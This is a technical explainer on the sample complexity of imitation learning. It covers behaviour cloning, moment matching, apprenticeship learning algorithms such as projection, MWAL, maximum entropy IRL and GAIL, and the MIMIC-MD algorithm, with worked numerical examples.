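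A simpler case shows where the factor of H goes. Suppose that every candidate is deterministic and that the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all N demonstrations. Consider a bad candidate, one that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction q of the expert's episodes. The chance that no demonstration exposes it is (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any such candidate escapes exposure is at most |Π|e^(−qN). This is below δ once q exceeds log(|Π|/δ)/N. An episode without a disagreement costs nothing and one with a disagreement costs at most H, so with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

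H · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is 1.7% of the maximum reward for any horizon H. The older argument bounds the error rate per step, then multiplies by H because a mistake could happen at any step of the episode. Counting whole episodes avoids this multiplication.

The proof for logarithmic loss follows the same plan with a different measure of error. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of two sets of probabilities, and apply it to entire trajectories. Minimising the logarithmic loss reduces this distance between learner and expert to order log|Π| / N. The distance limits the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because the two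 produce the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore pass from the expert's states to the learner's without an extra factor of H.

Logarithmic loss also tolerates imperfect training better than a count of mistakes per step. If training falls slightly short of the best possible score, the bound for logarithmic loss loosens by an amount proportional to H. With a count of mistakes, a similar shortfall can loosen the bound by an amount proportional to H².

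The two results agree once we count the policies. If Π contains every deterministic policy that uses the same rule at all steps, log|Π| is |S| log|A|, and the bound is of order |S|H log|A| / N. If the rule may differ between steps, log|Π| is H times larger and the bound again grows quadratically in H. The results therefore differ because of parameter sharing, the use of one set of parameters for all steps. In the 12-state example, a learner that knew the expert's rule never changes could pool 99 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The chance of missing a given rare state in all 4,950 draws is below one in a billion billion. Rajaraman and colleagues had already found this contrast in 2021 for experts that score actions with d features. Cloning has a gap of order dH²/N if the weights differ between steps, while another algorithm achieves dH/N if the weights are shared, in both cases up to logarithmic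 factors.

For small shared classes, the linear rate is also the best possible. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm has a gap of order at least H/N. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics and may query the expert, and mistakes are easy to recover from. So although a simulator can remove the quadratic growth in problems without sharing, it cannot improve on the linear rate for all shared classes.

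The result depends on the expert being deterministic. If the expert is stochastic, the gap can be of order H√(log|Π| / N), so the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows with H² even when the policy is shared. The faster 1/N rate that Rajaraman and colleagues found for stochastic experts is compatible with this because it applies to the average gap. A learner that copies observed frequencies may do better than the expert on one dataset and worse on another, and these differences can cancel in the average.

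Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In both tasks the expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the imitator was a network with the same architecture, trained from new random weights. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total at about 1. Under the theory, the gap between expert and imitator should then not depend on episode length. In Walker2d the gap hardly changed as episodes grew longer, and in BeamRider it shrank a little, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples.

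In two other tasks the gap did grow with the horizon, clearly when a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order and slightly when a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex for longer sequences, and a rough measure of complexity based on the network's weights rose accordingly. A long horizon can therefore still make imitation harder by making log|Π| larger. The imitator in these tests could also represent the expert's policy, because the two networks had the same shape, whereas a robot that learns from a person may not be able to represent that person's policy.

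### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Without realizability, the loss can again grow quadratically with the horizon H, even for a shared policy. If the best candidate policy errs at a rate ε on the expert's states, more data will not remove the error, and Foster and colleagues note that the loss can be of order εH².

Queries can help here for a reason largely unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern, while the right response at the second step is simple. A learner with only recordings has to reproduce the pattern, but DAgger can ignore it and learn to correct the consequences at the second step.

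Viano and colleagues developed this idea into an algorithm called OVI. Their learner has to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward of taking an action now and then following the expert. This function is sometimes much easier to represent than the expert's policy. For example, an expert may choose between two equally good routes based on an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a wall. A policy that copies the expert must represent that detail, but the value function doesn't depend on it because both routes have the same value.

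OVI learns the policy one step at a time, starting with the first. To learn the rule for step h, it runs the rules already learned for earlier steps and queries the expert for an action in each state it reaches. It then alternates between choosing the candidate value function that gives the expert's actions the highest values relative to the learner's and raising the probability of actions with high values under that function. The final rule for step h is the average of all the versions produced by these updates.

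The number of queries OVI needs depends on the size of the class of value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. But the guarantee is loose. For a gap of ε, the bound is of order H⁵Q⁴/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the horizon and Q is the cap on an episode's total reward. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, Q can be as large as H, and the bound then grows as H⁹. Viano and colleagues leave open whether a better dependence on the horizon is possible.

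A simplified version of OVI uses one rule for all steps. It was tested against cloning and DAgger on four standard control tasks. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learner's layers had between 2 and 64 units. Each method received ten expert trajectories or ten rounds of queries. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the expert but did worse with smaller learners, while OVI performed well even with layers of two units. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, although network size is only a proxy for what a learner can represent.

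Demonstrations alone would not have been enough for this guarantee. Viano and colleagues constructed problems with two steps and two candidate value functions in which any learner that cannot query the expert needs on the order of |S|/ε demonstrations. They also showed that when the dynamics are unknown, even a learner that knows the reward exactly and can query the expert can need on the order of |S|/ε rounds of interaction, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. A learner with known dynamics already has that information.

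## How do known dynamics let a learner match an expert without the reward?

Behaviour cloning compares the learner with the expert one decision at a time. A learner that knows the dynamics can compare whole policies by predicting where a candidate policy would lead and checking that against where the expert went. This approach is called moment matching because it tries to match the expert's moments, which are averages such as the expected time in the right lane.

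### Planning for the worst reward

Suppose the learner knows only that the true reward belongs to some class R. It can look for the policy whose worst shortfall against the expert, over all rewards in R, is smallest:

minimise over π the maximum over r in R of [Ĵᵣ(πᴱ) − Jᵣ(π)]

Rajaraman and colleagues gave this general form in 2021 and showed that it covers many practical algorithms. Jᵣ(π) is the value of policy π under reward r, and Ĵᵣ(πᴱ) is an estimate of the expert's value from the demonstrations. The learner has to estimate only the expert's value, because it can use the known dynamics to compute its own value exactly under any reward.

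The imitation gap then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Suppose Ĵᵣ(πᴱ) is within ε of the expert's true value for every reward in R. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, and it falls short of the estimate by at most ε. The learner's chosen policy has a worst-case shortfall no larger than that. Replacing the estimate with the expert's true value adds at most another ε, so the imitation gap is at most 2ε.

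Conversely, imitating the expert gives an estimate of the expert's value if R contains 1 − r whenever it contains r. A policy that falls short of the expert under 1 − r exceeds the expert under r by the same amount. So if a learner's gap is at most ε under both rewards, its value under r is within ε of the expert's, and we can compute the learner's value from the known dynamics. With known dynamics, imitating the expert is therefore as hard as estimating the expert's value, up to a factor of two.

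If R contains every reward between 0 and 1, the worst shortfall is the sum over the steps of the total variation distances between the learner's occupancy measure and the estimate of the expert's. Unlike a count of wrong decisions, this sum reflects the consequences of a mistake. In Ross and Bagnell's example, where the learner is lost from the first of 100 steps in one episode out of ten, the occupancy measures differ by 0.1 at every step. The sum is 10, which equals the reward the learner loses on average. In their 2021 paper on moment matching, Swamy and colleagues proved more generally that an average mismatch of ε per step leaves the learner's expected total reward at most on the order of εH below the expert's.

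Matching can also suggest what to do in states that the demonstrations never show. Suppose the robot in the corridor has ten demonstrations without a slip, so cloning gives it no guidance for the drain. The recordings show the expert at the far end at step 4 every time, and the robot knows that it will slip in one crossing out of ten. If it strides out of the drain, it too is always at the far end at step 4, so striding gives the better match. This is only a guess, since an expert who stays in the drain after a slip could have produced the same ten recordings.

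### Matching a few features

Abbeel and Ng assumed a much smaller class of rewards, the weighted sums w·φ(s) of k known features that they used to describe driving. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Episodes have no fixed end. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon.

A policy's feature expectations μ(π) are its expected discounted totals of the k features. The policy's value is w·μ(π), so the expert's value depends on its behavior only through its k totals. If μ(π) is within ε of the expert's μᴱ, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for any permitted weights w.

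The projection algorithm, the simpler of the two that Abbeel and Ng proposed, finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy, compute its feature expectations, and call this point μ̄.
2. Set the weights to w = μᴱ − μ̄. This rewards the features in which the learner is behind the expert and penalises those in which it is ahead.
3. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
4. Use the known dynamics to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, and compute its feature expectations.
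5. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μᴱ on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations, then return to step 2.

Suppose an expert driver on a three-lane road spends 30% of the time in the left lane, 60% in the right and 10% in the middle. The features are the shares of time in the left and right lanes, so μᴱ = (0.3, 0.6). The algorithm starts with a policy that always keeps to the middle, which has features (0, 0). The weights are then (0.3, 0.6), and the best policy for them always keeps right, with features (0, 1). The point nearest the expert on the line between the two policies is (0, 0.6), a mix of 60% right and 40% middle. The new weights are (0.3, 0), and the best policy for them always keeps left. After that step, the mix is about 22% left, 47% right and 31% middle. The distance to the expert has fallen from 0.67 to 0.30 to 0.15, and the next step reduces it to 0.12.

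The learner picks one policy at random from the mix at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. It may therefore spend a whole trip in the left lane where the expert would have changed lanes, even though the two match on average.

The algorithm has to consider its earlier policies as well as its latest one when it chooses weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on AI alignment, describes the method as training a classifier that the learner cannot fool, and warns that responding only to the learner's latest strategy can produce an endless loop. In the lane example, choosing weights only against "always right" gives (0.3, −0.4), which leads to "always left", and choosing them only against "always left" gives (−0.7, 0.6), which leads back to "always right".

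With the mix, every round makes progress. The best policy for w scores at least as high on w as the expert does, so the line towards it passes closer to μᴱ than μ̄ is. Abbeel and Ng show that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round until it reaches ε, which takes at most on the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

rounds. The learner must also estimate μᴱ from m demonstrations. A standard bound on the error of an average, applied to each feature in turn, shows that with probability 1 − δ a gap of at most ε requires no more than

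m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of states does not appear in either formula. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

For 15 features, a gap of 10% of the maximum value and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used one per driving style in a simulated motorway test, where the features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the careful style, the driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane and never crashed, and the learned policy spent 60% there and almost never crashed. In a style that aimed to hit other cars, the driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. The algorithm evidently copied the driver's priorities,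 whether or not they made for good driving. However, a person chose the final policy from 30 candidates by watching them, so the test provides little evidence of how well the automatic choice works.

A second test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks the agent was in. The learner performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied recorded actions, and guessed in cells where it had none, needed far more demonstrations because it had to see the expert in thousands of separate cells.

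### When the learner can beat the expert

A learner that matches the expert's features performs about as well as the expert, so it can't do much better. Syed and Schapire removed this limit in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They assumed that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, for instance that speed is good and collisions are bad. After the designer flips the sign of the bad features, every weight is zero or positive, and the weights add up to 1.

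They then treated the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a mix ψ of policies and an opponent chooses the weights. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of the min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μᴱ]

This is the minimax problem again with the sign reversed, so v* is the margin over the expert that the learner can guarantee. The margin is never negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the learner can then do at least as well as the expert by playing the best policy for those weights.

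The margin is positive if some mix of policies beats the expert on every feature. Suppose the expert scores 0.5 for speed and 0.8 for avoiding collisions, and another policy scores 0.6 and 0.9. The other policy is better by 0.1 whatever the weights are, so the learner should prefer it. A learner that matched the expert's features would score only 0.5 and 0.8.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, computes that policy's feature expectations, and lowers each feature's weight according to how well the policy did on it relative to the expert. Features on which the learner lags therefore gain relative weight. The algorithm returns an equal mix of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection algorithm. MWAL's bound on the number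 of demonstrations also lacks the factor k, although Syed and Schapire believed that their proof would remove it for the projection algorithm too.

In a driving simulator, the projection algorithm and MWAL both learned from a fast driver who ignored other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm matched the driver's speed and collision rate. MWAL drove equally fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. A second driver went slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied this too, while MWAL drove at medium speed and never crashed or left the road.

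MWAL reached the same result with no demonstrations, by maximising its worst-case value. The improvement over the bad driver therefore came from the assumed signs of the features, not from the driver's behaviour. If a sign is wrong, for example because the expert has good reason to drive slowly near a school, the true reward lies outside the assumed class and the learner may do worse than the expert.

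A designer who doesn't know whether a feature raises or lowers the reward can include both the feature and its negative. A learner that beats the expert on one then does worse than the expert on the other, so v* is zero and the learner has to match the expert. The same applies to the class of all rewards between 0 and 1, because it contains 1 − r for every r. So a learner cannot guarantee that it will beat the expert without some knowledge of what is good.

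### One linear program instead of many rounds

The projection algorithm and MWAL both solve a full planning problem in every round. Abbeel and Ng suggested an alternative at the end of their paper: choose the visit probabilities directly. Syed, Bowling and Schapire developed this idea in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008). For a task with a fixed horizon, the unknowns are the entries dₜ(s, a) of the learner's occupancy measure. They must not be negative, and they must satisfy

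Σₐ d₁(s, a) = ρ(s) for every state s

Σₐ dₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) · Pₜ(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ and every step t before the last

The first line fixes the starting distribution. The second requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. Any numbers that satisfy both are the occupancy measure of some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability dₜ(s, a) / Σₐ′ dₜ(s, a′). If the policy never reaches s, it can take any action there.

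Because P is known, these constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, and so are the feature expectations. To solve Syed and Schapire's game, the program maximises B, subject to the learner's expectation for every feature exceeding the expert's by at least B. To match the whole occupancy measure, it minimises the sum of the absolute differences from the expert's recorded frequencies, which a standard reformulation also makes linear. The result is a single policy, so the learner does not have to choose one at random at the start of each episode.

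The matching problem is easier to solve for d than for the policy directly. The probability of reaching a state at step 3 contains products of the policy's action probabilities at steps 1 and 2. Xu and colleagues show that the problem can therefore be non-convex in the policy, so a search that makes only small improvements is not guaranteed in general to find the best one. In terms of d, the problem is linear, and a solver finds the best solution in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

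The corridor problem has only 32 unknowns. But a seven-joint robot arm has seven positions and seven velocities, and dividing each into just ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ states. For problems of that size, the learner must go back to improving a policy by trial and error in the simulator.

### Choosing among policies that match

Many policies can have the same feature expectations. In the lane example, a driver who changes lanes during each trip and a driver who picks one lane per trip may have identical averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, chooses the distribution over trajectories with the greatest entropy among all those that match the expert's feature expectations. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice assumes as little as possible beyond what the features require.

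If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, which is w·φ summed over its steps. If three routes have total rewards of 2, 2 and 1, the driver takes each of the two better routes with probability 0.42 and the worse one with probability 0.16. The algorithm finds w by maximising the probability of the recorded trajectories. The gradient of the log-probability is the expert's average features minus those the model predicts, so it is zero exactly when the two match. Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of taxi journeys.

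A formula that gives high-reward trajectories more probability also makes good luck more probable. Suppose the robot creeps over the wet patch in two runs of the corridor. In one it crosses safely and earns 2, and in the other it slips, strides out and earns 1. The true chances are 90% and 10%, but if the model multiplies them by e² and e respectively and rescales them to sum to 1, the chance of a slip falls to about 4%, which no policy could achieve. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this error by spreading probability only over the robot's choices and leaving the dynamics unchanged.

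Like Abbeel and Ng's method, this one assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its exponential formula also describes how an imperfect expert behaves, but the guarantee on the imitation gap holds even if the expert behaves differently. If a real policy matches the expert's feature expectations, its value equals the expert's for every reward in the class. Matching them may not identify the weights, because several rewards may explain the same behaviour.

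### A neural network in place of the features

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), known as GAIL, does not need a list of features. It trains one neural network as the policy and another, the discriminator, to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. Xu and colleagues write its objective for a fixed horizon as

min over π of the max over c of Σₜ { E[log cₜ(s, a)] under the learner + E[log(1 − cₜ(s, a))] under the expert's data }

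The discriminator's output c lies between 0 and 1 and should be high for the learner's pairs and low for the expert's. The best possible discriminator gives each pair the value d / (d + dᴱ), where d is the learner's probability of the pair and dᴱ is the pair's frequency in the demonstrations. A pair that the learner visits three times as often as the expert gets 0.75.

Each training iteration runs the policy in the simulator, updates the discriminator, and improves the policy by reinforcement learning with −log c as the reward. The reward is 0.29 for a pair with c = 0.75 and 1.39 for a pair with c = 0.25, the value the best discriminator gives when the expert visits the pair three times as often as the learner. The reward for a given pair changes as the policy changes. With the best discriminator, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy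 measures, which is another measure of the distance between distributions. When this divergence is small, the total variation distance is also small.

GAIL therefore belongs to the same minimax family, and it estimates the expert's behaviour from the raw frequencies in the demonstrations. It uses the dynamics only through sample runs, so it can handle robots that are far too complex for a linear program. The user doesn't have to name the reward's features, but the discriminator still restricts the reward. In a continuous world the learner never returns to exactly a recorded state, so an unrestricted discriminator could distinguish every one of the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and would give the policy no useful direction. In practice the discriminator network has to generalise between nearby states, and the worst-case argument covers only rewards that the network can represent.

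### How many demonstrations matching needs

For a finite number of states, a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1, a short argument bounds the gap. Let d̂ₜ be the frequencies in the N demonstrations at step t, and let π be the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to them in total variation distance (TV), summed over the steps. Then

gap ≤ Σₜ TV(dₜ^πᴱ, dₜ^π) ≤ Σₜ TV(dₜ^πᴱ, d̂ₜ) + Σₜ TV(d̂ₜ, dₜ^π) ≤ 2 Σₜ TV(dₜ^πᴱ, d̂ₜ)

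The first inequality is the general bound on the imitation gap. The second is the triangle inequality, with the data as the intermediate point between the expert and the learner. The third holds because the expert's policy is one of the candidates, so the learner's policy fits the data at least as closely as the expert's does.

What remains is the sampling error. If the expert is in a state with probability p, the recorded frequency of that state has a standard deviation of at most √(p/N). The expected total variation distance at one step is therefore at most half the sum of √(p/N) over the states. That sum is largest when all states are equally likely, and then equals √(|S|/N). Adding up H steps and multiplying by 2 gives

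expected gap ≤ H√(|S|/N).

The bound is now linear in the horizon, while cloning's bound, of order |S|H²/N, is quadratic. But the new bound shrinks more slowly as N grows, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for cloning. With 12 states and 50 steps, the new bound is 5 at 1,200 demonstrations and 2.5 at 4,800. Ignoring constants, cloning has the better bound once N exceeds |S|H², which is 30,000 in this example. Both bounds are about 1 at that point.

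For some tasks, the actual loss is far below the bound. Xu and colleagues tested a problem with 19 good states and a dead end that any wrong action leads to. With one demonstration of 1,000 steps, cloning lost 998.9 of the 1,000 available points and matching lost 0.7. A wrong action traps the learner in the dead end, which the expert never visits. This creates a large mismatch with the expert, so matching avoids wrong actions even in states the demonstration doesn't cover. The exception is the last step, where a wrong action has no later steps to affect.

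The same researchers also describe problems in which the bound is tight up to a constant. In these problems, no action affects the next state, so a mistake does not change the states that follow. Suppose an episode has one step and is equally likely to start in either of two states, but four of the ten demonstrations start in one state and six in the other. A learner that takes the wrong action 20% of the time in the state with four demonstrations matches the observed frequencies exactly as well as one that always copies the expert. Matching frequencies therefore does not favor the right action, even though the expert took it in every demonstration.

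### Matching the noise

Matching can do worse than leave a tie. A 2022 paper on replay estimation by Swamy and colleagues constructs a problem in which matching favours an action that the learner has seen the expert avoid.

In one example, a drone is over either open ground or trees. It starts over trees with probability 1/√N, which is 0.1 for N = 100 demonstrations. At step 1, the expert always takes an action that leads to open ground or trees with equal probability. Over trees, the only other action keeps the drone there. From step 2 onwards, the drone stays where it is and earns 1 point per step if it is over open ground. With H = 100 steps, the expert has a 50% chance of spending the last 99 over open ground, so it earns 49.5 points on average.

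The demonstrations will rarely split exactly 50 to 50 at step 2. Suppose 55 drones are over trees and 45 over open ground. A split at least this uneven in favour of trees occurs in about 18% of datasets. Suppose also that exactly ten demonstrations start over trees, and that in all ten the expert takes the usual action. The learner can copy that action or stay over the trees:

| | Copy the expert | Stay over the trees |
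|---|---|---|
| Chance of trees from step 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mismatch with the data at step 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mismatch with the data over steps 2 to 100 | 4.95 | 0 |
| Total mismatch | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward | 49.5 | 44.55 |

Staying over the trees raises their share to exactly the 55% in the data. This causes a small mismatch at step 1 but removes a mismatch of 0.05 at each of the 99 later steps. The matching learner therefore avoids an action that the demonstrations show the expert taking, and loses 4.95 points, about a tenth of the expert's reward. Cloning loses nothing here as long as at least one demonstration starts over trees, which is almost certain.

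Errors in the other direction do not make up for this loss. If the data show too much open ground, the learner would raise its share above 50% if it could, but no action does that, so it copies the expert and gains nothing. Averaged over all datasets, the loss is about 1.6 points.

Swamy and colleagues proved that for any horizon H of at least 4, there is a problem of this kind, with two states and two actions, on which the matching learner's gap is at least of order H/√N with constant probability. This settled a question that Rajaraman and colleagues had left open in 2020. The slow rate therefore comes from matching the raw frequencies, and a better proof cannot remove it.

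Running both cloning and matching and keeping the better policy can also fail. Swamy and colleagues combined this problem with one that is hard for cloning, and a coin flip at the start of each episode decides which one the learner faces. Both methods do badly on the combined problem.

The drone has enough information to avoid the loss. The recordings show the expert's action over trees, and the known dynamics imply that this action leads to an even split, so the 55 to 45 split in the recordings adds no information. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues, therefore copies the expert wherever the expert's action is known and matches the recordings only elsewhere.

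## How does combining copying with matching reduce error compounding?

Rajaraman and colleagues introduced MIMIC-MD in 2020. It was the first algorithm proven to reduce error compounding by using known dynamics in any problem with finitely many states and a deterministic expert. Its worst-case gap is of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, compared with |S|H²/N for cloning. "MD" stands for minimum distance, a statistical method that picks the candidate whose predicted frequencies are closest to the recorded ones.

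### Copy first, then match

The algorithm splits the N demonstrations at random into two halves. A state is "seen" at step t if a demonstration in the first half visits it at that step. An episode leaves the seen states when it first reaches a state that is not seen at that step. It counts as having left from then on, even if it later returns to a seen state. The algorithm then does the following:

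1. At every seen state, copy the expert's action.
2. For every step t, state s and action a, find the share of second-half demonstrations that have left the seen states by step t and are then in s taking a.
3. Among all policies that copy as in step 1, use the known dynamics to find the one whose own probabilities of these events are closest to the shares from step 2. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all steps, states and actions.

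Suppose one of ten demonstrations in the corridor contains a slip, and that demonstration is in the second half of the set. The five demonstrations in the first half are clean crossings, so the learner copies the expert's creeping at A, B and C. The only choice left that affects the reward is what to do in the drain at step 3. In the second half, one demonstration in five strides out of the drain and is at C on step 4, so each of these events has a share of 0.2. The learner can't match these shares because it slips only one time in ten. If it strides, each event has probability 0.1, and the total mismatch is 0.2. If it creeps, the mismatch is 0.6 because it also puts probability on events that the demonstrations never show, so the algorithm chooses to stride.

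If none of the ten demonstrations contains a slip, every share is zero, and striding and creeping both have a mismatch of 0.2. The algorithm may then choose to stay in the drain and lose 0.1 on average. Plain matching favoured striding in this case, so MIMIC-MD is not better on every dataset.

Combining copying with matching avoids the loss in the drone example, where plain matching reproduced an accidental 55 to 45 split in the data. Ten of the 100 demonstrations start over trees, and the chance that all ten fall in the second half is below 0.1%. Otherwise the learner has almost certainly seen both states at every step, so it copies the expert throughout and loses nothing, regardless of the uneven split.

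The algorithm defines the seen states using only the first half of the demonstrations, so the second half can stand in for new expert episodes, some of which reach states that the first half missed. If all N demonstrations defined the seen states, none would ever leave them, and every share would be zero.

### The proof

As long as an episode stays within the seen states, the expert and the learner take the same actions, so every such history up to step t has the same probability under both policies. These histories therefore contribute equally to each policy's expected reward at step t and cancel in the difference. The two policies also have the same probability, mₜ, of having left the seen states by step t.

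Let qₜᴱ(s, a) be the probability that the expert has left by step t and is then in s taking a, and let qₜ(s, a) be the same probability for the learner. The imitation gap is then

J(πᴱ) − J(π) = Σ [qₜᴱ(s, a) − qₜ(s, a)] · rₜ(s, a) ≤ ½ Σ |qₜᴱ(s, a) − qₜ(s, a)|,

summed over all steps, states and actions. The factor of one half is available because both sets of probabilities add up to mₜ at each step and the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rajaraman and colleagues use the whole sum, which changes only the constant.

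The analysis of cloning has to stop here. A cloned policy acts arbitrarily in unseen states, so the difference at step t could be as large as mₜ itself. MIMIC-MD can reduce the difference because it can compute qₜ for any candidate policy from the known dynamics. It can't compute qₜᴱ, which depends on the expert's actions in unseen states, but the shares q̂ₜ from the second half estimate it. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the triangle inequality gives, as it did for plain matching,

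gap ≤ Σ |qₜᴱ(s, a) − q̂ₜ(s, a)|.

This argument would still work if the learner also copied actions that appear only in the second half, because the expert's policy would remain a candidate.

We still need to bound the estimation error, beginning with mₜ. The same calculation as for cloning, but with N/2 demonstrations, gives a probability of at most 0.74|S|/N, on average over datasets, that the expert is in an unseen state at any given step. The expert can reach an unseen state at any step up to t, so mₜ is at most 0.74|S|t/N on average.

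An event with probability q has a standard deviation of at most √(2q/N) when we estimate it from N/2 demonstrations. The expert is deterministic, so there is only one possible action per state and therefore at most |S| events to estimate at each step. Their probabilities add up to mₜ. The sum of their standard deviations is largest when all the probabilities are equal, and is then √(2|S|mₜ/N). Substituting the bound on mₜ and dropping constants, the error at step t is at most

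√(|S|/N) · √(|S|t/N) = |S|√t/N.

The sum of √t over H steps is about two thirds of H^(3/2), so the expected gap is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N.

As the episode goes on, more demonstrations leave the seen states. This increases the possible loss in proportion to t, but it also gives the learner more data about where the expert goes afterwards, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√t. The estimation error is the product of the two, so it grows only as √t. For example, with 20 states, 10,000 demonstrations and constants dropped, the bound on mₜ at step 100 is 0.2, so about 1,000 of the 5,000 demonstrations in the second half may have left the seen states. That is 50 per state if they are evenly distributed. A random count of about 50 typically varies by 7, or 14%, so the estimation error is about 14% of 0.2, or 0.028. A cloned policy could lose the whole 0.2 at this step.

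If the learner has few demonstrations, |S|t/N exceeds 1 before the episode ends. Since mₜ is a probability, we can cap its bound at 1, which makes the error at that step of order √(|S|/N), as in plain matching. MIMIC-MD's guarantee is therefore the smaller of H√(|S|/N) and |S|H^(3/2)/N, up to constants. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability for a single dataset, with extra logarithmic factors. In 2021 they showed that no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2) in the worst case.

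The proof relies on a deterministic expert, because a single visit to a state then shows what the expert always does there. If the expert acts at random, one visit shows only one of its possible actions, and copying that action no longer makes the learner's policy identical to the expert's on the seen states. For such experts, the 2020 paper offers no better bound with known dynamics than cloning's |S|H² log N / N.

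### Why maximum likelihood is not enough

Cloning with logarithmic loss is an example of maximum likelihood: it chooses the policy under which the demonstrations were most probable. One might expect known dynamics to improve it. But for a deterministic policy that takes every recorded action, the probability of a demonstration is

ρ(s₁) · P₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · P_{H−1}(s_H | s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}).

The demonstrations have zero likelihood under any deterministic policy that departs from a recorded action. The policy's actions in unrecorded states don't affect this likelihood, and the transition probabilities P are the same for every policy. All deterministic policies that copy the recorded actions are therefore equally likely, whether or not the learner knows P. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the worst of these policies has a gap of order |S|H²/N, so maximum likelihood would need another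 rule to break ties.

MIMIC-MD uses the dynamics to predict where an unrecorded action would lead. In the dead-end problem, where any action other than the expert's leaves the learner stuck without reward, likelihood doesn't distinguish between the two actions in an unrecorded state. But no demonstration enters the dead end, even after leaving the seen states. A policy that might enter it can't match the second half of the demonstrations better than one that avoids it, and it matches worse if it therefore visits some ordinary state less often than the demonstrations do.

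Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) describe this as long-range planning. A learner can still make a mistake in an unseen state, but its mistakes need not add up over the episode if it recovers quickly. The researchers compare this to a car that has left the road. To get back, the driver has to know how the car will respond to the steering wheel.

### A linear program for the matching step

As with plain matching, finding the best policy directly is difficult because the objective involves polynomials of degree up to H in the policy's action probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) noted that no general method solves such problems in polynomial time. They also showed that an approximate solution is good enough, since the bound on the gap rises by at most ε if the solution's total mismatch is within ε of the smallest possible. The same allowance can cover small errors in the transition probabilities.

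A year later, Rajaraman and colleagues recast the problem as a linear program, which is convex and solvable in polynomial time. The unknowns dₜ(s, a) and the constraints on them are those of the earlier program by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, and copying adds one more set of linear constraints:

dₜ(s, a) = 0 for every state s seen at step t and every action a other than the expert's.

The objective needs more care because dₜ(s, a) combines episodes that have left the seen states with episodes that have not. The program printed in the 2021 paper compares dₜ with the raw frequencies in the second half of the demonstrations. Those frequencies include sampling noise from demonstrations that never left the seen states, and the proof above does not cover that noise.

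Xu, Li and Yu (2021), in *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms With Known and Unknown Transitions*, write out a target that avoids this noise:

target = kₜ(s, a) + q̂ₜ(s, a).

Here kₜ(s, a) is the probability that the expert is in s taking a at step t and has not yet left the seen states. The learner can compute kₜ exactly by starting with the probabilities of the seen states at step 1, following the expert's recorded actions through the known dynamics, and dropping any probability that reaches an unseen state. Every policy that copies the expert at the seen states has the same kₜ, so subtracting the target from dₜ leaves qₜ − q̂ₜ, the difference that MIMIC-MD is supposed to minimise.

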